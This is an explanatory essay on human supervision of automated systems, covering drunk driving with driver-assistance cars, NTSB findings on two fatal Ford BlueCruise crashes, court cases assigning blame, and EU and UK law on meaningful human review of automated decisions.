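| Level 3 | Taking over on request | Driving | User-in-charge, who must be fit to drive | Driver, who may look away but must stay ready |
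| Level 4, driverless service | Nothing | Not driving, if the car never asks them to take over | Passenger | Passenger |

The British column is approximate, because the Act does not use SAE's levels.

### What alcohol does to a supervisor

The laws are all based on the assumption that drunk people are bad at taking over, and the available experiments support this. In *Effect of different alcohol levels on take-over performance in conditionally automated driving*, Wiedemann, Naujoks and colleagues (2018) tested 36 drivers in a simulator at blood alcohol levels of zero, 0.05% and 0.08%. At 0.08%, drivers needed longer to take over and then controlled the car less well. At 0.05%, the effects were smaller and appeared in fewer measures.

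These drivers were awake and received a request to take over, which a Level 2 driver may not get. The man on the Bay Bridge had also drunk about twice as much as the most heavily affected group, so the results probably understate the danger he posed.

A driver supervising an assistance system has to notice a problem, judge it correctly and intervene, so small losses at each stage compound. If alcohol cut the driver's success rate at each stage from 80% to 60% (invented figures), the share of problems caught would fall from about 51% to about 22%, and a driver who had passed out would catch none.

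Lieutenant William White of the Austin police, quoted in Off the Kuff, suspects that driver assistance makes drunk drivers even less alert. He thinks a drunk person relying on the car is "just as dangerous" as a drunk person who is paying attention and driving. This is plausible, since sober people also stop watching a reliable machine, but it is one officer's opinion. To test it, researchers would have to compare the same drunk drivers with and without assistance, including on trips where the assistance fails.

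### Could assistance save lives anyway?

Crashes involving a drunk driver kill about 12,000 people a year in the United States. Many people will drive drunk whatever the law says, and a car that stays in its lane and brakes for the vehicle ahead may be safer than one a drunk person steers by hand. On this view, punishing people for relying on driver assistance could discourage these drivers from using a feature that might prevent a death.

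The benefit depends on two numbers. Let *m* be the risk of a crash on a drunk trip with assistance, as a fraction of the risk without it, and let *g* be the proportion by which assistance increases the number of drunk trips. Among people who have assistance and use it, the total number of crashes falls only if:

(1 + *g*) × *m* < 1

Suppose 1,000 drunk trips lead to 10 crashes without assistance and 8 with it, so *m* is 0.8 (these figures are invented). If people make another 250 drunk trips because they have assistance, the total returns to 10 crashes. If they make more than that, assistance increases the number of crashes, even though each trip is safer.

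Existing crash figures don't show the value of *m*. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that American insurers fund, reported little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes among drivers in general. Drunk drivers could benefit more, because they make more of the mistakes that lane-keeping corrects, or less, because they are worse at compensating for its failures. News reports don't settle the question either, because they cover arrests and crashes, while a trip on which assistance brought a drunk driver home safely would usually leave no record. Kelleher (2018) reported the arrest of another man whom police had found asleep in a Tesla on Autopilot, ten months after the Bay Bridge arrest. A drunk driver's crash in a hands-free Ford in Philadelphia led to a federal investigation.

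A case from Florida can support either side. A woman whose blood alcohol was more than twice the legal limit fell asleep in a Tesla in its self-driving mode. When she did not respond to its warnings, the car stopped in the middle of an interstate. Had she fallen asleep while steering by hand, she might well have killed someone. But a stationary car in a traffic lane is the kind of obstacle that drivers supervising driver assistance tend to miss. She might also have taken a taxi if her car had not had a self-driving mode.

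There is less evidence on *g*. White said that his department's drunk-driving specialists had not noticed drivers of Level 2 cars being impaired more often. This is weak reassurance, because police often spot drunk drivers by their swerving, which assistance may hide. In an Australian survey of 1,334 people, Leon Booth and colleagues (2020) found that about half would be likely to use a self-driving car after drinking, and more than a third thought they would drink more if they had one. Those answers concerned cars that need no supervision, so using one after drinking would be harmless and even welcome. The danger is that people will do the same in cars that do need supervision. In a 2022 survey by the Insurance Institute, which did not cover drinking, 42% of Autopilot users said they were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving.

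Even if *m* were well below 1, this would not justify an exemption. Under California's existing law, a drunk driver commits the same offence whether assistance is on or off, and AB 2502 would not have changed that. Someone who has already decided to drive drunk therefore has no legal reason to leave assistance off. The objection would apply to a law that punished drunk drivers more severely for switching assistance on, but none of the laws discussed here does so. An exemption would mainly affect people choosing between a taxi and their own car, and it would raise *g* by making their own car more attractive, without lowering *m*.

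Other measures can provide much of the benefit without encouraging anyone to let the car drive. The Insurance Institute has found that automatic emergency braking cuts rear-end crashes by about half, and it works while the driver is steering. California's court saw value in letting drunk drivers park and sleep. A car that could detect an unfit driver and pull off the road, instead of stopping in the middle lane, would offer a similar benefit for people who have already set off.

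## Dividing responsibility for a crash among driver, manufacturer and regulator

A drunk driver using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system, was in a fatal crash in Philadelphia. Ford and the federal government could also have prevented the deaths. Ford had built a system that would hold 72 mph in a 45 mph zone, and the government had not yet required cars to detect drunk drivers. The NTSB investigated her crash together with one in San Antonio eight days earlier, in which police saw no sign that the Ford's driver was intoxicated. Both cars were 2022 Mustang Mach-Es running BlueCruise.

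### Five seconds in Philadelphia

Shortly after 3 a.m. on 3 March 2024, a Toyota Prius broke down in the left lane of Interstate 95, and another driver stopped behind it to help. A Ford hit the second car at 72 mph, killing both stopped drivers. Neither the Ford's driver nor its software braked or steered to avoid the crash.

A hospital measured 0.126 g/dL of alcohol in the driver's blood serum about three and a half hours after the crash. Serum gives a higher reading than whole blood, so the NTSB divided by 1.2 to get 0.105. It then added back the alcohol her body would have removed since the crash, at 0.01 to 0.025 g/dL an hour. This gave an estimated blood alcohol level of 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL at the time of the crash, roughly twice Pennsylvania's legal limit of 0.08. She had also used cannabis at some point, and a photograph from the car's camera shows her holding what looks like a phone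 at the top of the steering wheel.

Her speed also left her less time to react. The road curved over a slight crest, but drivers could still see at least 524 feet ahead. A car covers that distance in about 5 seconds at 71 mph and 7.9 seconds at 45 mph. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver at the speed limit would probably have had time to start avoiding the stopped cars.

The Ford's driver may have had even less than 5 seconds, because a car ahead may have hidden the stopped vehicles until it swerved around them. The Ford's main computer kept only the last 2 seconds of data, so investigators couldn't tell. The driver who swerved avoided the stopped vehicles but lost control and hit the barriers, which suggests that the situation was hard even for someone who saw it.

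The software was unlikely to help at that speed. Above 65 mph, Ford's cruise control is designed to ignore stationary vehicles, because its sensors might mistake a distant sign or bridge for a stopped car and cause unnecessary braking. Automatic emergency braking was switched on, but it acts only when the sensors reach the top confidence rating of 5. They registered the stopped car 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of 0. In practice the driver was the only safeguard against a stopped car, and she may not have known this, since the owner's manual did not mention the 65 mph cut-off.

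### One second in San Antonio

The San Antonio driver had a much better view. A Honda was stopped in the centre lane of a straight, lit highway, probably with at least some of its lights on, and he could have seen it for about 12 seconds. The driver ahead of him changed lanes in time. The Honda's driver, who died, had a blood alcohol level of about 0.3 g/dL, which may be why he had stopped there.

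The Ford's driver was following directions to a charging station on the car's central screen. Its camera recorded where he looked during the last 5 seconds:

| Looking at | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Screen | 1.4 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Screen | 1.6 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Screen | 1.0 |
| Road | 0.2 |

He spent 4 seconds looking at the screen and 1 second looking at the road. Each look at the screen lasted no more than 2 seconds, the maximum that federal design guidelines recommend for a single glance, so each would have seemed acceptable by itself. But he never looked at the road long enough to work out that the Honda wasn't moving.

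### How the car counted both drivers as attentive

A driver monitoring system is supposed to catch this kind of lapse. Ford's worked as follows:

1. A camera on the steering column estimates where the driver is looking.
2. If the driver looks away from the road for 5 seconds without a break, the car displays a warning, usually with a chime.
3. If the driver still doesn't look back, the car adds a continuous sound and a vibration, and eventually slows to about 6 mph or stops.
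4. If the driver looks at the road for as little as 0.2 seconds, the timer normally returns to zero.

Because a short glance at the road resets the timer, a driver could watch a film for 4.8 seconds, look up for 0.2, and repeat this for an hour without a warning, while watching the road only 4% of the time. At 75 mph, the car would travel about 160 metres during each look away. In San Antonio, the driver's short glances kept resetting the timer, and the system rated him attentive with medium to high confidence.

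In Philadelphia the weak point was the camera's position below the top of the steering wheel, where it can't see an object that the driver holds between the wheel and the windscreen. The NTSB put a volunteer in a similar car, with a phone held where the driver's seemed to be. Whenever he looked at the phone, the system recorded that he was looking through the windscreen. It had rated the Philadelphia driver attentive with high confidence. Ford had also designed the system to detect only distraction, so it would still have rated her attentive if she had put the phone down and looked ahead while drunk.

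Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, has stricter tests. It expects a warning after the driver looks away for 3 seconds, or for a total of 10 seconds within any 30. Only a 2-second look at the road resets the timer. It also expects the system to detect a phone held at the top of the wheel.

None of the San Antonio driver's final glances would have reset that clock, but another warning might not have saved him. He had already received two in the half minute before the crash. The second came 8 seconds before impact, and about 3 seconds later he was looking at the screen again. Disabling hands-free driving for the rest of the trip after repeated warnings, as some manufacturers' systems do, would give drivers a stronger reason to pay attention.

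### What the NTSB attributed to each party

The NTSB distinguishes the probable cause of a crash from factors that contributed to it, and also lists wider findings. It divided these among the parties as follows:

- The Philadelphia driver failed to respond because of alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, and distraction, probably by her phone. She relied too heavily on the automation and misused it. Her speed, about 27 mph over the limit, contributed.
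- The San Antonio driver failed to respond because he was distracted, probably by the navigation screen, and relied too heavily on the automation.
- Ford contributed to the Philadelphia crash by not tying hands-free driving to the car's system for obeying speed limits. In San Antonio, the car's inability to detect the Honda contributed. The wider findings criticise Ford's driver monitoring, and its decisions to let drivers switch off emergency braking and set the speed control up to 20 mph over the limit.
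- The federal regulator, NHTSA, missed the legal deadline for a rule on impaired-driving technology. With its parent, the Department of Transportation, it also failed to require these cars to record what their automation was doing, and there was no federal guidance on how to design Level 2 systems safely. These criticisms appear among the findings, not the probable causes.

Both probable causes begin with a driver's failure to respond. Yet the same investigators write that decades of research have shown that people are "poorly suited for automation monitoring tasks". If that is right, Ford and NHTSA could have expected some drivers to fail to respond.

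The NTSB's recommendations reflect this better than its probable causes do. In letters sent in April 2026, it addressed three of its six new recommendations to NHTSA, two to Ford, one to the Department of Transportation and none to drivers. Telling people to pay attention has had little effect, whereas a manufacturer can change every new car it sells.

Ford could fairly reply that it had done more than some of its competitors. It allowed hands-free driving only on highways it had mapped, and its BlueCruise system monitored drivers' eyes, while some other systems had relied only on sensing a hand on the wheel. Two American organisations that rate these systems had scored BlueCruise well. Comparing BlueCruise with other systems would lead to a different conclusion from asking whether it was good enough.

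Better automatic braking would reduce how much depends on the driver. From September 2029, a federal standard will require most new cars to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, including at night. At 45 mph, a car that met the standard should have stopped before reaching the men in Philadelphia. Above 62 mph, the car must brake automatically but doesn't have to avoid the crash. Still, if the San Antonio car had begun braking 146 feet away, it would have hit the Honda at about 39 mph instead of 74. One study puts the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision at about 76% at 74 mph and below 1% at 39 mph.

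### Who holds the evidence

Dividing responsibility fairly requires knowing what the car was doing, and the manufacturer often controls that information. Investigators needed Ford's help, and a tool that is not for sale, to read the data from both cars. The NTSB said that without that data, police could not even have established that BlueCruise was on.

Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when the driver posted about it on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when federal investigators called. Manufacturers must report serious crashes involving Level 2 systems to NHTSA, but only once they know about them. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 and Ford 35. Tesla's cars notify the company of most such crashes automatically, so the totals can't show whose system is safer. A driver who argues that the automation contributed to a crash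 may have to ask the manufacturer for the evidence.

### Prosecuting the person behind the wheel

In criminal cases, the driver has usually been the only defendant. After an Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona in 2018, a prosecutor found no basis for charging the company. The safety driver was charged with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

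Federal investigators had named the test driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but they had also criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly and supervising its test drivers badly, and Arizona for weak oversight. Months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. The driver's guilty plea did not cover the failures by Uber or Arizona, and a conviction can in this way leave someone in the moral crumple zone.

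In December 2019, a commercially available Tesla on Autopilot left a freeway in Gardena, California, ran a red light at 74 mph and killed two people in another car. Prosecutors charged the driver with two counts of vehicular manslaughter but did not charge Tesla. The driver pleaded no contest, accepting conviction without admitting guilt, and received two years' probation in 2023.

Pennsylvania police announced charges against the Philadelphia driver in September 2024, including homicide by vehicle while driving under the influence. A charge is only an accusation, but her case differs from the other two because drunk driving is an offence even if nobody gets hurt. Prosecutors therefore don't have to show that a sober person would have supervised the car any better.

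### Benavides v. Tesla

A civil jury in Miami divided the blame for a similar crash. In April 2019 a man was driving a Tesla on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed a 22-year-old woman and severely injured her boyfriend, who was standing with her beside the SUV.

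In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and the driver 67%. It valued the losses at $129 million. Tesla's share of the compensation is 33% of that, about $42.6 million, because Florida generally makes each party pay only for its own share of the fault. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives the split as $19.5 million for the woman's estate and $23.1 million for her boyfriend.

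The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. That is about 82% of the $243 million total, and only the remainder pays for Tesla's one-third share of the harm. The total is therefore a poor guide to how much of the crash the jury blamed on the company.

According to CBT News' *Judge rejects Tesla's Autopilot fatality case*, Tesla argued that the driver was solely at fault and that the car had no defect. He had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control. The plaintiffs replied that Tesla had exaggerated what Autopilot could do and let drivers use it on roads it wasn't designed for. Ford's hands-free mode would not have switched on at an ordinary intersection, though the version that requires hands on the wheel works on most roads with clear lane markings.

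The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla has appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, and in July several outside groups, including the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), filed briefs supporting the company. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's page *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August.

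The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to throw out the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to the Chinese technology site 快科技 (2026). The limit would reduce the award only if the court applied it to Tesla's $42.6 million share of the compensation, which would cap the punitive damages at about $128 million. Three times the full $129 million is $387 million, well above the punitive damages the jury awarded.

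The business groups also make a broader objection, with the U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposing a legal duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features". A manufacturer has reason to complain if it learns what the law required only when a jury decides, six years after the crash, and another jury might disagree. But NHTSA has set no performance standard for driver monitoring in Level 2 cars, and no rule about which roads those cars may use. If manufacturers owed only the safeguards that regulators had already made standard, a regulator's delay would excuse the manufacturer. Clear federal rules would be fairer to both Tesla and the people its cars hit.

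### Why criminal law reaches the driver and civil law splits the fault

A criminal court finds a person guilty or not guilty of an offence and doesn't divide guilt by percentage. A driver whose criminal negligence helped cause a death is usually still guilty of manslaughter even if the car was badly designed, though the bad design may lead to a lighter sentence.

Drivers are also easier to prosecute than companies. Traffic law gives drivers specific duties, and a camera may show a driver breaking one. In a company, one engineer may know that the timer resets too easily, another may know that people watch films at the wheel, and a manager who knows neither may approve the design. It is hard to prove beyond reasonable doubt that any of them, or the company as a whole, was criminally careless. Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide in 1978 over three deaths in a Pinto whose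 fuel tank caught fire, and a jury acquitted the company in 1980.

In a civil case, the plaintiff generally has to show only that their claims are more likely true than not. The jury can assign each party a percentage of the fault, and a manufacturer can be liable for a defective design even if no employee committed a crime. Plaintiffs also have a practical reason to sue the manufacturer, since few drivers could pay $129 million in damages.

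Because of these differences, we can infer little about the company's share of the blame from a criminal conviction. The man in Key Largo could have been guilty of a crime and Tesla still 33% responsible.

Neither civil nor criminal courts do much to hold the regulator responsible. American law generally protects the federal government from being sued over policy choices, such as when to write a safety standard, and there is nobody obvious to prosecute for a missed deadline. A public investigation is therefore one of the few ways to examine NHTSA's part alongside the driver's and Ford's. But the NTSB can't order anyone to act, and lawyers can't use its conclusions as evidence in a suit for damages.

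### A car that can refuse to drive

In all these cases, a person was supposed to supervise the car. The US Congress has also called for cars to supervise drivers who may be drunk. In the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021, it directed NHTSA to require technology in new passenger cars that would detect an impaired driver and prevent or limit the car's operation.

The technology has to work passively, without requiring the driver to do anything such as blow into a tube. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2023) describes two approaches, which a car could combine. The car could measure the driver's blood alcohol, for example from the surrounding air, or check for signs of impairment in how the person drives and where they look.

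Measuring alcohol is simpler in one respect, because the law sets a clear threshold. Watching behaviour might also catch drowsy or distracted drivers, but the car would then have to identify which problem the driver had, because an alarm may help a distracted driver but can't make a drunk one sober. NHTSA left out drugs other than alcohol because the technology and tests are not ready, so the cannabis in the Philadelphia driver's blood would have been outside its scope.

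The law set a deadline of November 2024 for the final rule. NHTSA published a request for information in January 2024 and received more than 18,000 comments. In March 2026 the NTSB reported that NHTSA expected to finish analysing them by November 2026 and had given no date for proposing a rule or issuing a final one. Once the final rule is issued, manufacturers will have two to three years to comply.

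The NTSB says the delay "continues to expose the public to dangers posed by impaired drivers", and wants NHTSA to put available technology to use without waiting for a perfect standard. NHTSA says it still has to solve several problems, including false positives, in which a car prevents a sober person from driving.

False positives matter so much because nearly all drivers are sober. Suppose, using invented figures, that 2,000 of every million car trips have a drunk driver and the technology catches 95% of them, or 1,900. The table shows what happens to the sober drivers on the other 998,000 trips.

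| Share of sober trips wrongly blocked | Sober trips blocked per million | Sober drivers as a share of everyone blocked | How often it happens to a sober person who drives 1,000 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,980 | 84% | 10 times a year |
| 0.1% | 998 | 34% | Once a year |
| 0.01% | 100 | 5% | Once in 10 years |

If a system were right about 99% of sober drivers, five of every six people it stopped would still be sober. Even if it wrongly stopped only 0.1% of sober drivers, it would strand about 500,000 sober people a day, also assuming that Americans make 500 million car trips a day.

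That might still be worth it. In 2023, crashes involving a drunk driver killed about 34 people a day in the United States. If the technology prevented all of those deaths, it would strand nearly 15,000 sober people for each life saved. At $50 each for a taxi and lost time, that would cost about $730,000. The Department of Transportation values preventing a death at more than $13 million, so the benefit would exceed the cost even if the technology prevented only a tenth of the deaths.

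But this calculation leaves out the worst cases. A person whose car won't start may be trying to escape a wildfire or a violent partner. Errors may also repeatedly affect the same people, such as someone whose eye condition looks like drunkenness to a camera. That person could be stuck every morning, even if the average driver had trouble only once in ten years.

A second test could reduce false alarms. Suppose anyone the car flags has to blow into a sensor, and this test also catches 95% of drunk drivers but wrongly fails 1% of sober ones. If the two tests make unrelated mistakes, a false alarm rate of 0.1% falls to 0.001%, or about 10 sober trips blocked per million. Together, the tests would catch about 1,805 of the 2,000 drunk drivers, compared with 1,900 for the first test alone. NHTSA would have to decide whether a follow-up breath test is compatible with a law that calls for passive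 technology. The car could also respond less drastically, for example by limiting its speed, although a drunk driver at 25 mph can still kill a pedestrian.

The public may stop tolerating a safety measure long before its drawbacks outweigh its benefits. Because of a federal rule, most cars of the 1974 model year would not start until the people in front had fastened their seat belts. Drivers hated the requirement, and Congress abolished it in October 1974, although seat belts save lives.

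An accurate system would probably have kept the Philadelphia driver off the road, since she was far over the legal limit. It would not have stopped the San Antonio driver, who needed better monitoring of where he looked, or the drunk man in the Honda, whose car dated from 1999. If a car with such a system fails to recognise a drunk driver who then kills someone, the driver is just as guilty, but the victim's family can also ask the manufacturer why the car let her set off.

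## What the law demands of human oversight

Traffic law makes a driver responsible for supervising her car's software, usually without calling her an overseer. In banks, benefits offices and hospitals, the supervisory role more often comes from laws about personal data or AI. These laws can give a reviewer real power over the outcome, but an organisation can also benefit under them from adding a reviewer who has no such power.

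### How a reviewer can take a decision outside Article 22

The best-known European rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly serious way. A bank's refusal of a loan would normally qualify. What the bank must do depends on who decides:

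- If software decides alone and no exception applies, the decision is unlawful.
- If software decides alone and an exception applies, the decision is lawful. The exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, that a law authorises, or that the applicant has explicitly agreed to. Under the first and last of these, the applicant can still demand that a person reconsider.
- If an employee decides with the software's help, Article 22 doesn't apply, though the rest of the GDPR does.

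A bank that pays an employee to confirm every automated refusal with a click might claim that the employee makes the decision. If that claim succeeded, the applicant would be worse off than with no reviewer, because she would lose her right to demand a reviewer who actually considers her case.

Under guidance that European regulators adopted in 2018, human involvement has to be more than "a token gesture", and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in 2023, in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had closed after its software flagged suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases. The court found that Uber had not shown these reviews to be much more than "a purely symbolic act", partly because the company had not explained what qualifications or knowledge the reviewers had.

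Hennis (2026) notes in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* that Uber had built its own system and still owed people meaningful human involvement. Article 22 requires the same whether a company developed its software or bought it.

### The SCHUFA judgment

A second way round Article 22 was to split the work between two companies. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A bank refused an applicant a loan after receiving a poor score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the weight of each factor secret.

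SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the banks made the decisions. A bank could reply that one of its employees had made the decision, so it was not solely automated. If both were right, there was no solely automated decision, and Article 22 would protect nobody. The bank also couldn't have explained the score, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice rejected this division. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal. SCHUFA had therefore already made the decision that mattered, without any human involvement, by the time the bank employee signed.

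The judgment makes the rule harder to avoid, but not impossible. The court gave no figure for how closely a lender must follow a score for the rule to apply, and a bank that weighs the score against an applicant's savings and income may still fall outside it. An applicant would also struggle to show how closely the bank follows the scores, because only the bank has the records. The judgment doesn't ban credit scoring either, since an agency can still rely on one of the exceptions.

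### Article 14 of the AI Act, clause by clause

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires "high-risk" systems to be designed so that a person can oversee them, whereas Article 22 is about whether a person took part in a decision. High-risk systems include software for hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and policing, as well as AI safety components in products such as medical devices. The Act doesn't apply to purely military systems, and cars have their own approval rules.

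The first paragraph requires that people can oversee the system "effectively" while it is in use. The second gives the purpose as preventing or reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) highlights a phrase about risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and data quality. Oversight is therefore meant to deal with the risks that remain after the developer has met those requirements. The third paragraph requires more oversight where the system is riskier or more autonomous.

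The fourth paragraph lists what the system must enable the overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". In the table below, the middle column paraphrases the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, and the last column compares each clause with the evidence on how people perform.

| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | Why this may not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected results | Only six of 48 doctors and students mentioned unprompted that a heart-sound program had become less reliable |
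| (b) | Stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output | Warning people that they tend to miss rare road hazards made no significant difference |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing |
| (d) | Decide not to use the output, or disregard, override or reverse it | A reviewer with 14 seconds per case has no time for a ten-minute override |
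| (e) | Intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a "stop" button or something similar | An AI agent may already have sent the confidential email |

Clauses (a) to (c) deal with noticing and judging an error, and clauses (d) and (e) with stopping it. All five require the developer only to "enable" these actions, so a developer can comply by making an override possible, even if nobody ever uses it.

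Clause (b) is the most unusual of the five because it writes a psychological finding, automation bias, into the law. *Automation bias in the AI Act* examines how hard this would be to enforce. An inspector can check whether the screen displays a warning or whether staff took a course, but a doctor could get full marks in a test on automation bias and still accept the system's next wrong diagnosis. The article also argues that the Act focuses on the developer and does not properly address two causes of the bias, the system's design and the setting in which people use it.

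The fifth paragraph sets a much more concrete rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have checked it separately. If each checker wrongly confirms 20% of false matches (an invented figure) and their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm only 4%. But if the same blurry photograph misleads them both, the second check adds little. EU or national law can also waive the rule for policing, border control and asylum where two checks would be disproportionate. This exception is large because these are some of the main uses of the technology.

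### What the provider and the deployer each owe

Under the AI Act, the provider is the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. For the heart-sound program, the provider would be a software company and the deployer would be a hospital.

The provider has to build oversight into the program where that is technically feasible, and tell the hospital what else it needs to do. Under Article 26, the hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and give them the support they need. It also has to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the program and generally keep its logs for at least six months. Either the provider or the hospital could face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

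McClune (2026) complains in the opinion column *AI's human in the loop means you* that nobody specifies who this overseer is or how to enforce the duty. The first complaint is a little unfair, since only the hospital can know which of its doctors are suitable. But dividing the duties between provider and hospital does leave a gap. The provider could supply a clear display and a working override button, and the hospital could appoint an experienced doctor with full authority, then give her 300 recordings to check in one morning. Neither article sets a minimum time for a review or a maximum number of cases, so a regulator would have to argue that the doctor lacked "support" or that her oversight wasn't effective.

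### Why the duties have not started yet

The rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply in August 2026. In July 2026 the EU adopted an amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, that postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed fields, including employment, education, migration and essential services.
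- 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have to meet EU safety laws.

One reason for the delay is that the technical standards weren't ready. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service keeps up to date. Until they publish one on oversight, each provider has to decide for itself what "effectively" means.

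The high-risk rules will also generally exempt systems that were on the market before the relevant date, unless their design changes significantly. A private employer that buys a hiring program in 2027 and leaves it unchanged could therefore use it for years without Article 14 applying, although Article 22 of the GDPR already applies.

### Nine years of "meaningful" involvement in Britain

In a November 2017 House of Lords debate on putting the GDPR's rule into British law, one proposal was to state that human involvement must be meaningful. The speaker who opposed it agreed with the idea but thought the law already meant this, because "token human involvement will not be enough" (Parallel Parliament's *Data Protection Bill [HL]* (2017)).

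Parliament added the word "meaningful" in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. When judging whether human involvement is meaningful, an organisation must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using software to evaluate someone's characteristics or predict their behaviour.

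The same Act made automation easier. The old rule barred significant decisions made without a person, with a few exceptions. Since February 2026, British organisations have been able to automate most such decisions if they tell the people affected and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits still apply to sensitive data, such as health records. Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision making in the Data Use and Access Bill* called the change a material relaxation when the proposals were before Parliament. It also warned that ministers' power to define meaningful involvement by regulation could let them waive the limits for technology that a person can't practicably influence.

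The change moves human review from before the decision to after it. A claimant whose benefit stops may get a hearing, but only if she asks for one, and Cigna's forecast of appeals suggests that most people don't ask.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the law, applies the test to hiring in *Meaningful human involvement*, where it says that a person's involvement has to cover every candidate, not only those with high scores. If a manager carefully reads the 50 applications that the software ranked highest out of 1,000, the other 950 applicants have received a solely automated rejection. The ICO also rejects the argument that designing the scoring model counts as human involvement.

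In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights returned to the question and concluded that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough (quoted in Crick, 2026, *Human rights in the loop*). The committee wants a reviewer to be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the machine's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs enough time, and permission to act on that view.

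Taken literally, the committee's standard would disqualify many conscientious reviewers. Even participants in the heart-sound experiment who judged each recording first sometimes gave up correct answers when the program disagreed. A more realistic rule would require reviewers to have information that didn't come from the machine, such as what they learn by calling the claimant's employer.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights' report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), also criticises developers' freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. Its 20 recommendations include a dedicated AI law, prior approval for high-risk systems and duties of care for every company in the supply chain (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). The recommendations are not law. The government had two months to respond but made no commitments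 by the deadline, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

### Twelve mistaken assumptions

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) checks how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists twelve assumptions about oversight that are often wrong. The list is a good test of the statutes, although the paper doesn't offer a legal interpretation.

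| Mistaken assumption | What the law does about it |
|---|---|
| The system will operate only in the conditions its designers expected | The AI Act covers foreseeable misuse and makes providers disclose limitations |
| It will hand unusual cases to a person | Article 14 contains no explicit duty to do this |
| Automation doesn't influence people's judgement | Article 14 requires awareness of automation bias |
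| A decision isn't automated if a person supervises it | SCHUFA and the British "meaningful" test both reject this |
| The overseer has the authority to disagree | Article 26 requires it |
| People and machines do better together | No rule here requires the pair to outperform the machine alone |
| The overseer has working controls | Article 14 requires them |
| Explanations improve oversight | Article 14 partly relies on this |
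| Oversight can make up for a bad system | The AI Act sets separate requirements for accuracy |
| The overseer knows what to do | Article 26 requires competence and training |
| The overseer is able to do it | No rule here sets a minimum time or a required catch rate |
| The overseer wants to protect the people affected | No rule here requires this directly |

On paper, the AI Act does fairly well, especially on authority and controls, but some of the EDPS's examples show how an organisation can defeat those provisions. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different amounts of help. Advisers had the formal authority to change the result, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidelines on when to override it. Some local managers also discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny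 from above.

The row on explanations points to a problem with Article 14, which mentions interpretation tools to help overseers understand the output. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments with a program's help. When the program was wrong and gave a simple, limited explanation, the clinicians chose the right treatment significantly less often. A provider that adds such an explanation to comply with clause (c) could therefore make oversight worse.

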